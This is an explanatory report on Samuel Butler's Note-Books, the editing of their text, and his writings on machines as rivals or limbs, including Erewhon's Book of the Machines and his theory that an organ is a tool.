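# Samuel Butler's Note-Books on machines, tools and living things

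## What are the Note-Books, and how far can their text be trusted?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English writer, best known for the novels *Erewhon* (1872) and *The Way of All Flesh* (1903). For most of his adult life he also kept notes, short entries on whatever he had thought, heard or seen. Ten years after his death, his friend Henry Festing Jones published a selection of them as *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* (1912). In this report, "Note-Books" refers to that printed selection and "manuscript notes" to the unpublished originals. Some of the entries concern machines, tools and the bodies of living things. In them Butler treats a tool as a kind of limb and a limb as a kind of tool, and he doubts that there is a sharp line between living and dead matter. These ideas bear on *Erewhon*, in which a people destroy their machines out of fear. Anyone using the entries as evidence of what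 Butler thought, and when, needs to know how the text came about.

### Butler, Darwin and *Erewhon*

Butler was the son of a clergyman and the grandson of a bishop. After Cambridge he prepared for ordination and did parish work among the London poor, but gave up the idea because of doubts about infant baptism. In 1859 he sailed for New Zealand, where he farmed sheep in Canterbury Province, by his own account eighteen miles from the nearest house. He read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* there soon after it came out. In December 1862 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his unsigned dialogue on the book. Darwin saw a copy and praised it for "so clear and accurate a view" of the theory. Butler sold his sheep run in 1864, settled in London and studied painting.

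Darwin's theory of natural selection is roughly that animals or plants of one species differ slightly from one another, and more of them come into the world than can live to breed. Those whose differences suit their surroundings leave more offspring, which tend to inherit the differences. Over very many generations, these small advantages add up to new organs and new species. No creature has to want or plan anything. In an older theory, usually linked with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the creature itself plays a larger part. Habits and bodily changes that an animal acquires during its life pass to its young, so a blacksmith's strong arm might give his children stronger arms. Darwin allowed this process, called use inheritance, a secondary role. Butler came to think that Darwin had badly underrated it, though biologists have since abandoned it as a general account of evolution.

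In *Life and Habit* (1877), Butler argued that heredity is a form of memory and that an embryo grows by unconsciously repeating what its ancestors learned to do. He had admired Darwin at first, but he became a persistent critic in the three further books on evolution he wrote over the next ten years.

*Erewhon* came before all of these. Its narrator crosses a mountain range, modelled on country that Butler had explored in New Zealand, and finds a people who punish illness as a crime and treat crime as an illness. They have also destroyed most of their machines, because a treatise called the Book of the Machines persuaded their ancestors that machines were evolving and would one day rule mankind. Butler quotes it at length in chapters XXIII to XXV. *Highlights of the Samuel Butler Collection*, from St John's College, Cambridge, records that he published the novel anonymously and that it was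 an immediate success.

### How Butler made the notes

Butler carried a note-book and wrote down what he wanted to keep. In 1874 he began indexing his notes, which meant rereading them. He destroyed those he remembered using in his published books and rewrote the rest, shortening some and lengthening others. The work suggested so many new notes that the index was soon of little use. In 1891 he began again, and made it a rule to spend an hour every morning re-editing.

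In *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler*, an article based on the manuscripts, Holt (1945) reports that Butler copied the revised notes onto good paper in copying ink or had his secretary Alfred type them. When he had enough pages he sent them to the binder, and he kept a pressed copy of everything in Jones's rooms in case of fire. At his death there were six volumes. Holt counts 1,249 pages of text, about 662 typewritten and 587 in Butler's hand. Jones instead describes five bound volumes and more than enough loose sheets for a sixth of the same size, but Holt's sixth volume has only 109 pages of text, about half the length of the others. Appendices may explain part of the difference, since The Morgan, a New York library, catalogues a 1932 book whose nucleus came from appendices to volumes three and six.

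The manuscript notes are not a diary, because an early thought usually survives only in Butler's second or third version, and he could update an old entry without starting a new one. In a note on eating bacon for breakfast while abroad, for example, Butler says that he no longer wants the bacon, but that he did "when this note was written". Jones dates the later remark to 1893 and the original note to 1880. Readers can tell that the paragraph には combines the two only because Butler happened to mention the change.

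Butler destroyed notes in 1874, two years after *Erewhon* appeared. If he had used any early notes for its machine chapters, they were the kind he threw away. Finding little alarm about machines in the surviving notes is therefore weak evidence that he felt little. He may have thought he was finished with the subject.

### What Jones did to them

Jones, who had known Butler since 1876, was frank about his methods in the preface to Butler's Note-Books. He considered printing the volumes as they stood but decided against it because too many entries were of no general interest, others were "of a kind that must wait", and the notes were so disordered that a philosophical reflection might stand between the name of a good hotel and a remark about a pantomime. He had already published six groups of notes in a review, the *New Quarterly*, between 1907 and 1910. For the book he marked further entries,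 had them copied, and shuffled the copies until he had grouped them under subjects such as "Mind and Matter" or "Cash and Credit".

He also changed the words. He cut repetitions, corrected what he took for errors and removed "causes of reasonable offence". He combined notes where they would condense into one, and filled any remaining gaps with a few words, usually borrowed from another note. He revised titles and invented them for the many notes that had none. He kept the date of a note only "when anything seemed to turn on it". In the *New Quarterly* each entry had carried a reference to its place in the manuscript. He dropped these references, reasoning that readers could not check them, and promised the British Museum a copy of the book with every source marked.

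Jones's editing is defensible. Butler had written, about editing letters, that an editor should stay close to the text but be free to alter it at discretion. Jones believed he had heard Butler speak the substance of every note many times, so he is unlikely to have given Butler an opinion that Butler did not hold. But an editor who knows a writer's voice that well can also join passages without readers noticing.

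One might suspect such a join in the note called "Tools". It runs for several paragraphs on what makes a stone or a hammer a tool, then reduces all tools to the hammer and the lever. The closing sentence declares that an organ is a tool as well, though nothing earlier in the paragraph leads up to this. We can't tell from the printed page whether Butler liked the abruptness, as he often did, or Jones found the sentence elsewhere and thought it belonged there.

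Holt's work gives some idea of how far the shuffling went. Holt had access to the six volumes at Williams College in Massachusetts and traced about twenty passages of the 1926 edition to them. Material on page 17 comes from the fifth manuscript volume, on page 23 from the second, and on pages 26 and 27 from the first. According to Jones, New Zealand and evolution fill the earlier volumes, while Homer and Shakespeare's sonnets, which occupied Butler in the 1890s, fill the later ones. Notes printed a few pages apart may therefore have originated many years apart.

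### Which of the machine texts are notes

The best-known pages on machines in the Note-Books are not notes at all. Jones added them, in a chapter headed "The Germs of *Erewhon* and of *Life and Habit*", and he supposed that Butler had left them out of the manuscript because they had served their purpose. There are three of them:

- "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to the *Press* of 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius", which casts machines as man's successors. The British Museum's copy was defective, and Jones completed the text from a reprint that the newspaper made in 1911.
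- "Lucubratio Ebria", an article that Butler sent from England and the *Press* printed on 29 July 1865. It casts machines as man's limbs. The Latin title means roughly "a drunken night's study".
- A letter of 18 February 1876 to Thomas William Gale Butler, a friend from art school and no relation, which contains the first sketch of the theory of heredity as memory. Butler's pressed copy was imperfect, and he filled some of the gaps later from memory.

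These three have firm dates, but Butler's recollection of them is less reliable. In a 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he placed the 1865 article "shortly after" the 1863 letter, although more than two years separated them and he had travelled across the world in between.

The actual notes on tools, bodies and matter are in three other chapters, which begin on pages 9, 66 and 74 according to the contents page of Butler's Note-Books. Jones printed the notes listed here without dates, but a few can be dated roughly from Butler's own words.

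| Chapter | Notes | Clue to the date |
|---|---|---|
| I, "Lord, What is Man?" | "Man and His Organism", "Tools", "Organs and Makeshifts", "Cotton Factories" | None |
| I | "Joining and Disjoining" | Written after New Zealand, but restates a note made there |
| I | "Our Trivial Bodies" | First part about 1881 |
| V, "Vibrations" | "Germs within Germs" | About 1877 or later |
| V | "Atoms and Fixed Laws" | None |
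| VI, "Mind and Matter" | "Motion" | 1887 or later |
| VI | "The Omnipresence of Intelligence" | Perhaps before April 1882 |
| VI | "Matter and Mind", "Organic and Inorganic", "The Power to make Mistakes", "The Super-Organic Kingdom", "Feeling" | None |

The clues to the notes' dates vary in strength. In "Our Trivial Bodies" Butler says that Handel is a living power 122 years after his death. Handel died in 1759, so Butler wrote the sentence in 1881 or very near it. In "Motion" he regrets a phrase in the last pages of *Luck, or Cunning?*, which came out in 1887. "Germs within Germs" refers to the theory of *Life and Habit* by name. The date for "The Omnipresence of Intelligence" is the weakest, since it rests on the tense of one verb. Butler writes that Darwin "leans" towards granting plants intelligence, which suggests that Darwin was still alive, though people also write about the dead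 in the present tense.

Butler says that "Joining and Disjoining" repeats one of the first notes he ever made, in a New Zealand book that he later destroyed. The idea therefore predates *Erewhon*, but the wording is later, and the printed text doesn't show how much later.

For most of the notes on the list, there is no clue to the date. Jones chose the order of the 1912 book, so that order can't show that the calm notes on tools are the view of an older man who had outgrown the alarm of 1863. "Tools" might go back to the 1870s or belong to the last years of Butler's life, and only dates could establish that he changed his mind. The Note-Books are good evidence that Butler held certain ideas and thought them worth rewriting, but poor evidence for the order in which he came to them. Where an argument depends on a single word or on the link between two sentences, some doubt always remains about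 whether it came from Butler or Jones.

### Later editions

Jones's selection remained the standard text for a long time. He and A. T. Bartholomew re-edited it as the twentieth and last volume of the Shrewsbury Edition of Butler's works. The Spectator's *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* (1926), a short notice of that volume, suggested that newcomers to Butler might well begin there. After Jones died in 1928, Bartholomew became Butler's literary executor and made a new selection, *Further Extracts* (1934). McNab, in *Samuel Butler*, a review of that book for the Christchurch *Press*, liked Bartholomew's refusal to classify the extracts. Bartholomew printed them in chronological order, with an account of how Butler worked and the comments Butler had left on his own revisions. Geoffrey Keynes and Brian Hill published another selection in 1951, drawn largely from the two earlier ones.

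None of these was complete. Hans-Peter Breuer made the first attempt at a full text, and his Volume I, covering 1874 to 1883, appeared in 1984. In a 1985 review, *Butler's thoughts on the wing*, Mating welcomed an edition that gave every note in chronological order, but found factual errors in the annotations and a fair number of misprints. Entry 69 in Breuer's edition bears Butler's title "From a New Zealand note book of mine now destroyed" and dates from April 1861. That notebook may well be the lost one he mentions in "Joining and Disjoining".

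Mating reported that the edition would run to five volumes, with the second due in 1987, but it is uncertain whether the second ever came out. Any note on tools or matter that Butler entered by 1883 should be in its proper place in Breuer's first volume, though its wording may come from a later revision. The manuscript is the most reliable guide to the order of the notes after 1883. It is in the Chapin Library at Williams College, and there are copies in the British Library and at St John's College, Cambridge.

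## Are machines man's rivals or his limbs?

Between 1863 and 1872 Butler gave two accounts of what machines are. In one, they are a new kind of life that will replace man as ruler of the earth. In the other, they are parts of the human body that lie outside it. The two accounts seem incompatible, since a man's own arm can't conquer him, but Butler published both in the same month of 1865 and included both in *Erewhon*.

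### The letter of 1863

Butler opens the 1863 letter by praising modern engineering. He traces machinery from the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Animals and plants have changed far more slowly. He concludes that a "mechanical kingdom" has followed the mineral, vegetable and animal ones, and that existing machines are only its first crude members.

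If machines evolve, they need an equivalent of natural selection, and Butler proposes usefulness to man. He also claims to find rudimentary organs in machines, meaning parts that have lost their use but show what an ancestor was like. When an acquaintance who had seen the manuscript asked for an example, Butler pointed to the small bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. On early pipes it was broad and flat, and it kept the hot bowl from marking the table. He adds that such relics are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection works faster than natural selection, though less surely.

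Butler argues that machines can develop without growing larger. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct. As machines develop, they gain "self-regulating, self-acting power", the ability to run without a person correcting them. Butler expects this power to do for machines what intellect has done for man. He predicts that they will eventually surpass people in strength and self-control, since they will feel no greed, jealousy or guilt.

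Butler expects man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thinks man will probably be better off, because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and above all make them. Machines already help to make other machines, but he thinks courtship between steam engines is a long way off. This argument is weaker than he makes it sound, because a farmer depends on his sheep and still kills them. Butler answers that machines can't eat people, and that livestock are happier on the whole because people eat meat, though the second point is surely a joke. Dependence would give machines a reason to keep some people alive, but not to consult them. It would also end once machines could reproduce unaided, which Butler allows may happen because people want it to.

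Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. If readers object that this is impossible, he says, they prove that their slavery has already begun. But people could not give up wheat either, and that does not make them slaves to it. The letter's stronger argument is that each improvement serves somebody's interest and more people spend their lives tending machines, until people depend on machines in a way that nobody chose. This can happen without any ill will or plan on the machines' part.

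### The article of 1865

R. A. Streatfeild reprinted the 1865 article in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler opens it by describing a late glass of hot whisky and water, and presents what follows as half a dream. But in the letter he sent with the article, he said he had weighed almost every sentence and had written it "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

According to the article, chance and circumstance, not choice, moulded animals' limbs over millions of years, but man's ancestors learned to add limbs on purpose. Butler calls these additions extra-corporaneous limbs, and the creature that has them a "machinate mammal". He imagines an ape-like ancestor that carried a stick for so long that it came to stand upright. It then used the stick to beat its younger brothers, and later as a lever.

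The mind grew along with the body, chiefly because the hand could hold things up for inspection. An opossum can grip with its tail, but the tail is too far from its eyes for this. The bee has a high civilisation, but it is "poorly off for hands" and has never learned to add to its body, so it changes too slowly for people to notice.

Butler argues that people inherit tools as well as bodies. They are children of the plough, the ship and the printing press, which earlier generations added to themselves and handed on. For Butler, an Englishman's umbrella is an organ he uses in the rain, his pocket-book holds his memory, and his watch matters more to him than his whiskers. Butler calls the railway train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once.

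Butler concludes that it is a mistake to "animalise" machines and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He blames this mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper" without mentioning that he was that correspondent. He had played a similar trick in 1863, when he signed a letter A.M. and both defended and criticised his own dialogue on Darwin as though someone else had written it. Darwin, who read that letter in 1865, told Butler that the self-criticism had especially amused him.

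The article also ranks peoples by their implements, and the ranking is racist. Butler puts Aboriginal Australians at the bottom and describes the condition of tribes with few tools as "scarcely human at all". He compares Chinese civilisation to that of ants because, he claims, the Chinese have failed to invent new limbs. He was wrong even on his own terms, since the Chinese were printing books centuries before Europeans. The ranking also follows from how he uses his theory. If tools are parts of the body, people with fewer tools have less of a body, and Butler then treats them as less human.

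Butler then applies the same measure to his own society. He says the main varieties of mankind are now the rich and the poor rather than races. A rich man can attach part of a P. and O. steamship to himself and sail to England whenever he likes, while a poor man's legs carry him only a short way. Butler proposes to rate men by their horse-power, which makes the Rothschild banking family the most astonishing organisms ever seen. He compares people's respect for the rich to a dog's reverence for man, and insists that there is nothing unworthy in it. The passage is satire, and Butler admits that his remarks are open to question and that "more highly organised" does not mean "better", though he adds no such caution to what he says about other peoples.

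Butler's picture of the rich man raises a difficulty for the theory that machines are limbs. His "really well-developed specimen of the race" has a carriage, two horses and a coachman, which makes the coachman part of someone else's body even though he has limbs and wants of his own. A train is also an awkward limb, because its passengers use it for only one journey and the railway company can refuse to carry them. Calling machines limbs may mean they are not mankind's rivals, but it doesn't settle who controls them or which people become limbs of others.

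### Two views in one month

Butler later gave a tidier account in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), which Hartog (1910) introduced in a later edition. He recalls that the view of machines as rivals offered plenty of amusement, but that he soon felt he would have to give it up. He therefore left it "at once" for the view of machines as limbs, and published that "a few days or weeks later". He says he believed more in the second piece than in the first, though he thought the second was worse written.

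Butler's 1863 letter and his article on machines as limbs were in fact two years apart, and in between he returned to the view that machines are rivals. As he recalls in the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865 for the *Reasoner*, a London paper run by G. J. Holyoake. The new version appeared on 1 July as "The Mechanical Creation", four weeks before the *Press* printed the limb article.

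Butler had almost certainly finished the limb article before "The Mechanical Creation" came out. In the limb article he mentions "the late Mr. Cobden", the politician Richard Cobden, who died on 2 April 1865. Mail from England took about two months to reach New Zealand, so he must have written the article between April and early June. His rejection of the case for machines as man's successors was already at sea or in Christchurch when London readers met the enlarged version of that case. He therefore did not simply try one idea, reject it and move on to the other.

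### How machines breed in *Erewhon*

The rival view fills most of chapters XXIII to XXV of *Erewhon*. The Book of the Machines begins with the possibility of machine consciousness and later takes up machine reproduction, which Butler had left vague in 1863. Critics say that machines can never become living things because they have no reproductive system. The treatise's author, an unnamed Erewhonian, rebuts this objection in stages.

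He first defines a reproductive system as any system for reproduction, so a machine that regularly makes other machines has one. He thinks this holds even though man has to help, because red clover can't reproduce without the humble bee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. It also holds for a machine that makes thimbles but is not itself a thimble. A butterfly lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly, and most ants and bees never breed at all. To the objection that no steam engine has ever built a whole steam engine, he answers that an engine only looks like a single thing and is really "a city or society", each part of which has its own special breeders.

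*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, treats this last step as an early account of collective reproduction, in which many different machines together do what no single one could. But as Atmore (2014) points out in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, the claim depends on how one defines reproduction, and the Erewhonian defines it very broadly. A bee carries pollen but contributes nothing to the plan of the clover, whereas an engineer designs the engine, decides whether to build it and alters the design for the next one. If man plays so large a part, then it is people and machines together that reproduce, which is close to the view that machines are limbs.

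The treatise has a better argument, which doesn't depend on comparing engines with flowers. Machines can't struggle for existence, so people do it for them. A man prospers by using the best machines, and if he neglects them he falls behind and may even die. The Erewhonian describes this as the machines rewarding and punishing their servants, but competition between people is enough to explain it. Competition also explains why he wants the whole country to act, since anyone who gave up machinery on his own would lose to his neighbours.

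The treatise's author proposes a milder remedy than "Cellarius" did in 1863. He admits that people without tools, or knowledge of how to make them, would die out within six weeks, so he asks only for the destruction of the improvements of the last three hundred years. Butler also takes the comforting argument about domestication, which "Cellarius" made himself, and gives it to opponents with whom the treatise's author has "nothing in common".

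His answer to them is little more than horror. He says he can no more bear the thought that machines will surpass his descendants than the thought that any of his ancestors was not human. Yet he argues from evolution for much of the treatise, and anyone who had accepted Darwin would notice that evolution implies the nonhuman ancestors he can't bear to think of.

### The defence of machines

Butler includes only one serious reply to the treatise, by another unnamed Erewhonian, who argues that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs" and that a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. Atmore calls this an argument from prosthetics. On this view, the quarrel rests on the mistaken belief that machines and humanity were ever separate.

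Much of the reply comes straight from the 1865 article, and the passages on the train, the umbrella and the coachman are nearly word for word. Butler says in *Unconscious Memory* that he lost his only copy of the article before he wrote *Erewhon*, so he must have kept a draft or remembered it unusually well.

A new worry is that people may waste away even if machines are limbs and never rebel. The defender of machines fears that they will make people's powers so equal that competition will slacken, and that people with weak bodies will survive and pass on their weakness. In the end the body might become "purely rudimentary", like the bump on the tobacco pipe, with nothing left of a man but soul and mechanism. He does not explain how machines could level people's powers when, as he also says, only millionaires possess the full set of limbs. *Babbage Meets Darwin* presents the fear of decay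 as part of Butler's case against the machines, but in the novel their defender expresses it.

The defender loses, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a figure they reach after years of arguing over a mangle, a kind of laundry press. Civil wars then nearly ruin the country. In chapter XXVI, which Butler added in 1901, the narrator remarks that the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery" because they sacrificed common sense to logic. Butler says in *Unconscious Memory* that he already thought in 1870 and 1871 that the best way to look at machines was as limbs. He gave that view only a couple of pages, partly because of the lost copy and partly because "there was more amusement in the other view".

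### Did Butler mean the warning?

Some early reviewers read the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, and professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin. He did not name the book that such an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" would naturally be aimed at, but said he was surprised that no reviewer had guessed it.

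In a letter to Darwin, catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler called the idea that machines would supplant mankind "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He told Darwin that he put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity could make an absurdity plausible, and that his target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler. According to the editors' notes to the letter, Joseph Butler compared God's government as the Bible describes it with the principles at work in nature, and argued from the likeness that God had created both.

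Samuel Butler said he hid his aim because the novel already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the puzzle was more amusing without one. He did not mention that Darwin had used a quotation from the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*. He later wrote to Darwin, promising to send the new edition of *Erewhon*, in which he had made clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

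These letters are good evidence that Butler was not mocking Darwin, but weaker evidence that he meant nothing at all by the chapters, because he was apologising to a man he revered and had every reason to make light of them. In *Unconscious Memory* he says, more seriously, that he began with the hypothesis that man is a mechanism and inferred that machines might come alive. But he was then explaining how he had arrived at the theory of *Life and Habit*, so he had a motive to present an old joke as a step in an argument.

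Hans-Peter Breuer, who later edited the manuscript notes, linked the chapters with another religious argument in the title of his 1975 article, *Samuel Butler's "The Book of the Machines" and the Argument from Design*. In the best-known version of that argument, William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) reasons that animal bodies are as intricate as machines and so, like machines, must have a designer. Atmore holds that Butler accepted the likeness between bodies and machines but drew the opposite conclusion. Butler's description of a watch as a little animal descended from clocks supports this, because Paley had used a watch to show that an intricate thing needs a maker.

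Atmore also notices that some of the treatise's arguments contradict one another. One passage describes an engine that breaks down as refusing to serve, as if it had a choice, but another describes both men and engines as having no will of their own. Atmore takes this as a reminder that Butler was writing satire.

But the comparison has a weakness as an attack on Paley. Every watch has a maker, and watches improve only because people redesign them, so Paley could have accepted the whole history of clocks without giving up his conclusion. Butler had noticed this problem, and recalled an "uneasy feeling" that if men were machines, they too must have a designer and somebody to wind them up.

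According to the web page *darwin among the machines*, the historian Lewis Mumford took a middle position on the 1863 letter, discounting only its closing call to destroy all machines. His reading is more accurate than treating everything as a joke, though it attributes to Butler a prediction he had rejected by 1865. Butler never dropped the claim that machines have made people what they are and that people can no longer do without them. Both sides in *Erewhon* accept this claim, and Butler did not need it for his parody of a bishop.

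### Later readers

Later writers on machine intelligence mostly took up the warning. In 1879 George Eliot imagined machines that would repair and reproduce themselves while human beings dwindled away. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* gives ample evidence that she could have reached the idea on her own. In a 1951 lecture on intelligent machinery, the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage and referred his audience to *Erewhon*. George Dyson named a 1997 book after the 1863 letter and applied its idea of machine evolution to computers and the internet. A writer on the blog Rough Type, who had known the letter mainly through quotations in Dyson's book, found the full text online and reprinted it, misdated to 1865. The writer thought new predictions that people would become the servants of artificially intelligent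 machines had made the letter more relevant than ever.

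## What makes a thing a tool, and is an organ a tool too?

In his 1865 article, Butler called tools limbs but did not say what makes something a tool. In the note "Tools", he defines a tool as anything that an intelligent being uses to reach an end. The word therefore implies someone with a purpose, who must also see how to achieve it and make or find a suitable thing. Butler says that few things grow ready for use, since even a stick has to be cut. People can be tools too. Calling one man the tool of another means that the other is using him, which makes him "a machine in use".

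### Use and recognition

Butler says that, strictly, a thing is a tool only while someone is using it. A stone becomes a tool when a man picks it up to drive in a nail, and stops being one when he throws it away. A hammer lying in a box is a tool only in a looser sense, because people can see what it was made for and often use it. Matter thus passes between what Butler calls a "toolish or organic" state and an "untoolish or inorganic" one. The word "organ" comes from the Greek for an instrument, so "organic" can mean "serving as a tool", but it also has its usual meaning of "living". Butler does not separate the two meanings, though he would need a further argument to show that a stone in use is alive.

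The simplest tool Butler can think of is a piece of gravel in a road. If gravel already lies where a road is to pass, and the builders leave it there because it suits them, he counts it as a tool, but he does not count a similar piece a yard outside the line of the road. This is hard to reconcile with the strict rule, under which the stone has to be in somebody's hand, because the gravel becomes a tool as soon as the builders recognise its usefulness, before any cart has run over it. Butler also suggests that the word might cover the remains of a tool if they still show what it was. That would include a flint axe in a museum, which the strict rule excludes.

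On any of these tests, what makes a thing a tool lies outside it. Butler finds it in someone's recognition of what a hammer is good for and in the force directed through it, not in the hammer's head or handle. Whether a tool is good also depends on the user, so the same tool may suit one man and not another. He goes too far when he says that a complex machine made for children is a toy because their aim isn't serious. A child damming a stream with a toy spade is using it to reach an end, and the definition doesn't require the end to be important.

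In "Joining and Disjoining" Butler sorts everything into string and knives, or things that join and things that separate. Nothing is purely one or the other, and the classification depends on the purpose one has in view. A hedge keeps a flock together but also keeps it out of the corn, and even a knife joins, since it helps to bring potatoes into a man's stomach. "Tools" closes with a similar reduction to the hammer and the lever, each of which Butler regards as the other turned upside down. Its abrupt last sentence is "And an organ is only another name for a tool."

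### Why an organ might be a tool

Butler gives his reasons in *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887). One is the word itself. Scientists call any part of the body with a function an organ, and he thinks unguarded expressions reveal people's real opinions. That is weak evidence, since people also say that the sun rises. His better argument is that no clear break separates a body from its equipment. He ranks tools by their distance from protoplasm, the jelly-like substance of living cells:

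1. Parts of the body that are not protoplasm, such as bone and skin.
2. Things the body picks up or shapes directly, such as a stone for throwing.
3. Things made with the help of those, such as flint arrowheads.
4. Simple compound tools worked by hand, such as hammers and spades.
5. Machines made of many tools, often driven by steam or water.

Protoplasm can't work a steam engine directly, but it can work a hand, and the hand can turn a tap on the engine. Butler takes this ranking of tools by how directly protoplasm works them from biologists who held that only protoplasm is alive. He rejects that view, but the ranking doesn't depend on it.

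In "Man and His Organism" Butler describes the two ends of this scale. At one end, even an eye, a tooth or a fist has something of the "non-ego" about it, meaning that its owner uses it and so stands a little apart from it. At the other end, a locomotive seems quite separate from the body, but it must "kiss the soil of the human body" from time to time, meaning that people must handle it to keep it working. The note is undated, but nearly the same passage appears in a chapter of *Luck, or Cunning?* that he was writing in February 1886.

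"Organs and Makeshifts" adds an account of how organs change. Butler went out sketching without his water-dipper and used the top of a pencil tin instead. He says organs come to change their uses and then their forms in the same way, "or at any rate partly". The qualification is needed because an organ can take on a new use without anyone searching for a substitute.

### From machines as limbs to limbs as machines

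In chapter II of *Unconscious Memory*, Butler describes how this line of thought led him to a theory of heredity. While writing *Erewhon* he thought it best to see machines as limbs, but was not satisfied. After finishing *The Fair Haven*, he set out to see "not only machines as limbs, but also limbs as machines", and at once felt on firmer ground.

If an arm is a machine, somebody must have made it, just as people make spades. Butler supposed that we had made our organs for our own convenience, and then had to explain how we could have done so without knowing it. People do many things out of habit, without thinking. An embryo has never grown an arm before, but its ancestors have done so many times. Their habit could be the embryo's own only if it and its ancestors were in some sense the same person.

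He had got this far by the spring of 1874. In the 1876 letter to Thomas William Gale Butler he set out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. People do difficult things unconsciously only after long practice, as when a pianist plays a hard piece.
2. Reading, walking, breathing and digesting differ from playing the piano only in degree, and digestion is the oldest habit.
3. A baby in the womb makes a pair of eyes without being conscious of it, so it must have done so very often before.
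4. It can have done so only in earlier generations, reaching back to the first cell.

According to the letter, the baby grows because it wants to, like a man who goes into the City to buy railway shares. It gets through "his tadpoles" by rote, then "his fish trick", then arms and legs. "Doing his man" is a newer lesson and gives it more trouble. The baby becomes conscious only when it meets surroundings too new for habit.

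Butler argues in *Life and Habit* that parent and child are one person, because identity survives any amount of change if the change is gradual. People call the Thames the same river at Oxford and at Greenwich. An embryo an hour before birth is far more like the newborn baby than the baby is like a man of eighty, so anyone who counts the baby and the old man as one person can't reasonably deny that the embryo is that person too. Butler continues back through the fertilised egg to both parents, and concludes that all living things are one with the first cell. But if a hen's egg is also one with a salmon, being the same person as the hen can't explain why the egg makes feathers. The egg's particular line of descent might explain that, whether or not hen and egg are the same person.

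The argument from practice has a more serious fault. Butler observes that practised actions become unconscious, and infers that complicated unconscious actions must once have been practised. But natural selection can produce complicated unconscious actions, such as the growth of an embryo, without practice, because embryos that grew badly left fewer descendants.

A man at the Century Club objected to Butler that memory is always conscious. Butler says in a note that if his critics deny him the word "memory" for heredity, he can deny it to them for recalling yesterday's dinner. He thinks showing this "can be easily done", but he doesn't do it in the note. The physiologist Ewald Hering had also connected heredity with memory, in a lecture of 1870. Butler first heard about the lecture in September 1877, when his own book was almost finished.

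### Can habits be inherited?

In "Accident, Design and Memory", Butler says that memory preserves what creatures have learned but originates nothing. Something new arises when a creature feels a want and plans to meet it, or makes use of an accident. This explains how anything happens for the first time, but the theory then depends on use inheritance, because a new skill doesn't help descendants who don't inherit it. In the note "Acquired Characteristics", Butler asks of this kind of inheritance, "who can doubt it?"

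In the autumn of 1877 Butler reread the *Origin of Species* and was "horrified" to find Darwin arguing that inherited habit could not have produced the most remarkable instincts of bees and ants. Worker ants do not normally breed, so they have no offspring to inherit what they learn. Butler had not known until then that he was defending a doctrine of Lamarck's. He wrote a chapter in reply and kept his theory, but Darwin's example is still a strong objection to it.

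Biologists rejected use inheritance in the twentieth century. Neill (2014) explains in *The Machinate Literary Animal* that Mendelian genetics had by then supplied a mechanism of inheritance that fitted natural selection. Neill also points to later work on inheritance outside the genes. An animal's surroundings can affect which of its genes are active, and some of these changes may pass to its young. Animals also learn from one another, and human culture alters the conditions under which natural selection works. But Butler's theory that embryos remember how to build themselves requires offspring to inherit a skill because their ancestors practised it, and the theory is wrong because none of these processes works that way.

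Butler's definition of a tool holds up better. The stone was a tool even though nobody had made it, so a hand can be a tool for the person using it, however hands evolved. The heart is a harder case because it beats without anyone using it on purpose. To count it as a tool, Butler needs another intelligent user inside the body, and he believed in one because of unconscious memory.

### Who uses the tools?

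Butler's notes treat organs as tools but differ on who uses them. "Man and His Organism" describes man as a walking tool-box that "a piece of very clever slime" made for itself. The difficulty, in Butler's account, is that the tools make and work the tools. For instance, he says individual cells saw a need for valves in the blood vessels and supplied them. In "Our Organism" the tool-box has an unseen operator, and mistaking the body for the workman is like mistaking a saw for the carpenter. In "Evacuations" the real man is his sperm cells, and his eyes, ears and legs are tools that serve them.

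These answers conflict, since a body whose tools work themselves doesn't need a hidden user. Butler says in *Luck, or Cunning?* that if protoplasm is the user, someone will point out that it consists mainly of oxygen, hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon, and will look for a user behind those. The search ends in a soul separate from matter, which he would not accept. He preferred to live with the contradiction. An amoeba, a single-celled animal, makes a temporary stomach by wrapping itself around its food, so it is both the stomach and its maker.

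This is less absurd than it sounds, because one thing can be both user and tool. A man may use his right hand to bandage his left. But Butler's definition requires a user who wants an end and sees how to reach it, and he offers no independent evidence that the cells of a valve do either. He seems to credit them with foresight because otherwise the valve would not be a tool.

The self-regulating machine that Butler foresaw in his 1863 letter poses a different difficulty, because it may serve nobody's end. If it has no purposes, it is no more a tool than the stone the man threw away. If it has purposes of its own, it is a user, and people might be among its tools. The definition doesn't rule out such a machine, but the machine wouldn't be a tool. The example of the locomotive doesn't rule it out either, because the need for human hands was a fact about Victorian engines, and Butler admits that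 machines of his fifth degree need no constant contact with the body. Even a simple pump is a hard case if it keeps running after everyone who wanted the water has gone, since it can still flood the field although by the strict rule it is no longer a tool.

### Is a person the tools or the work?

If the body is only a set of tools, a person's life may lie elsewhere. In "Cotton Factories" Butler asks whether the truer life of a factory is its machinery or the bales of goods it produces, since the machinery exists to make the goods. He supposes people are right to identify a man instinctively with his body, but he thinks a man's life lies at least as much in his work.

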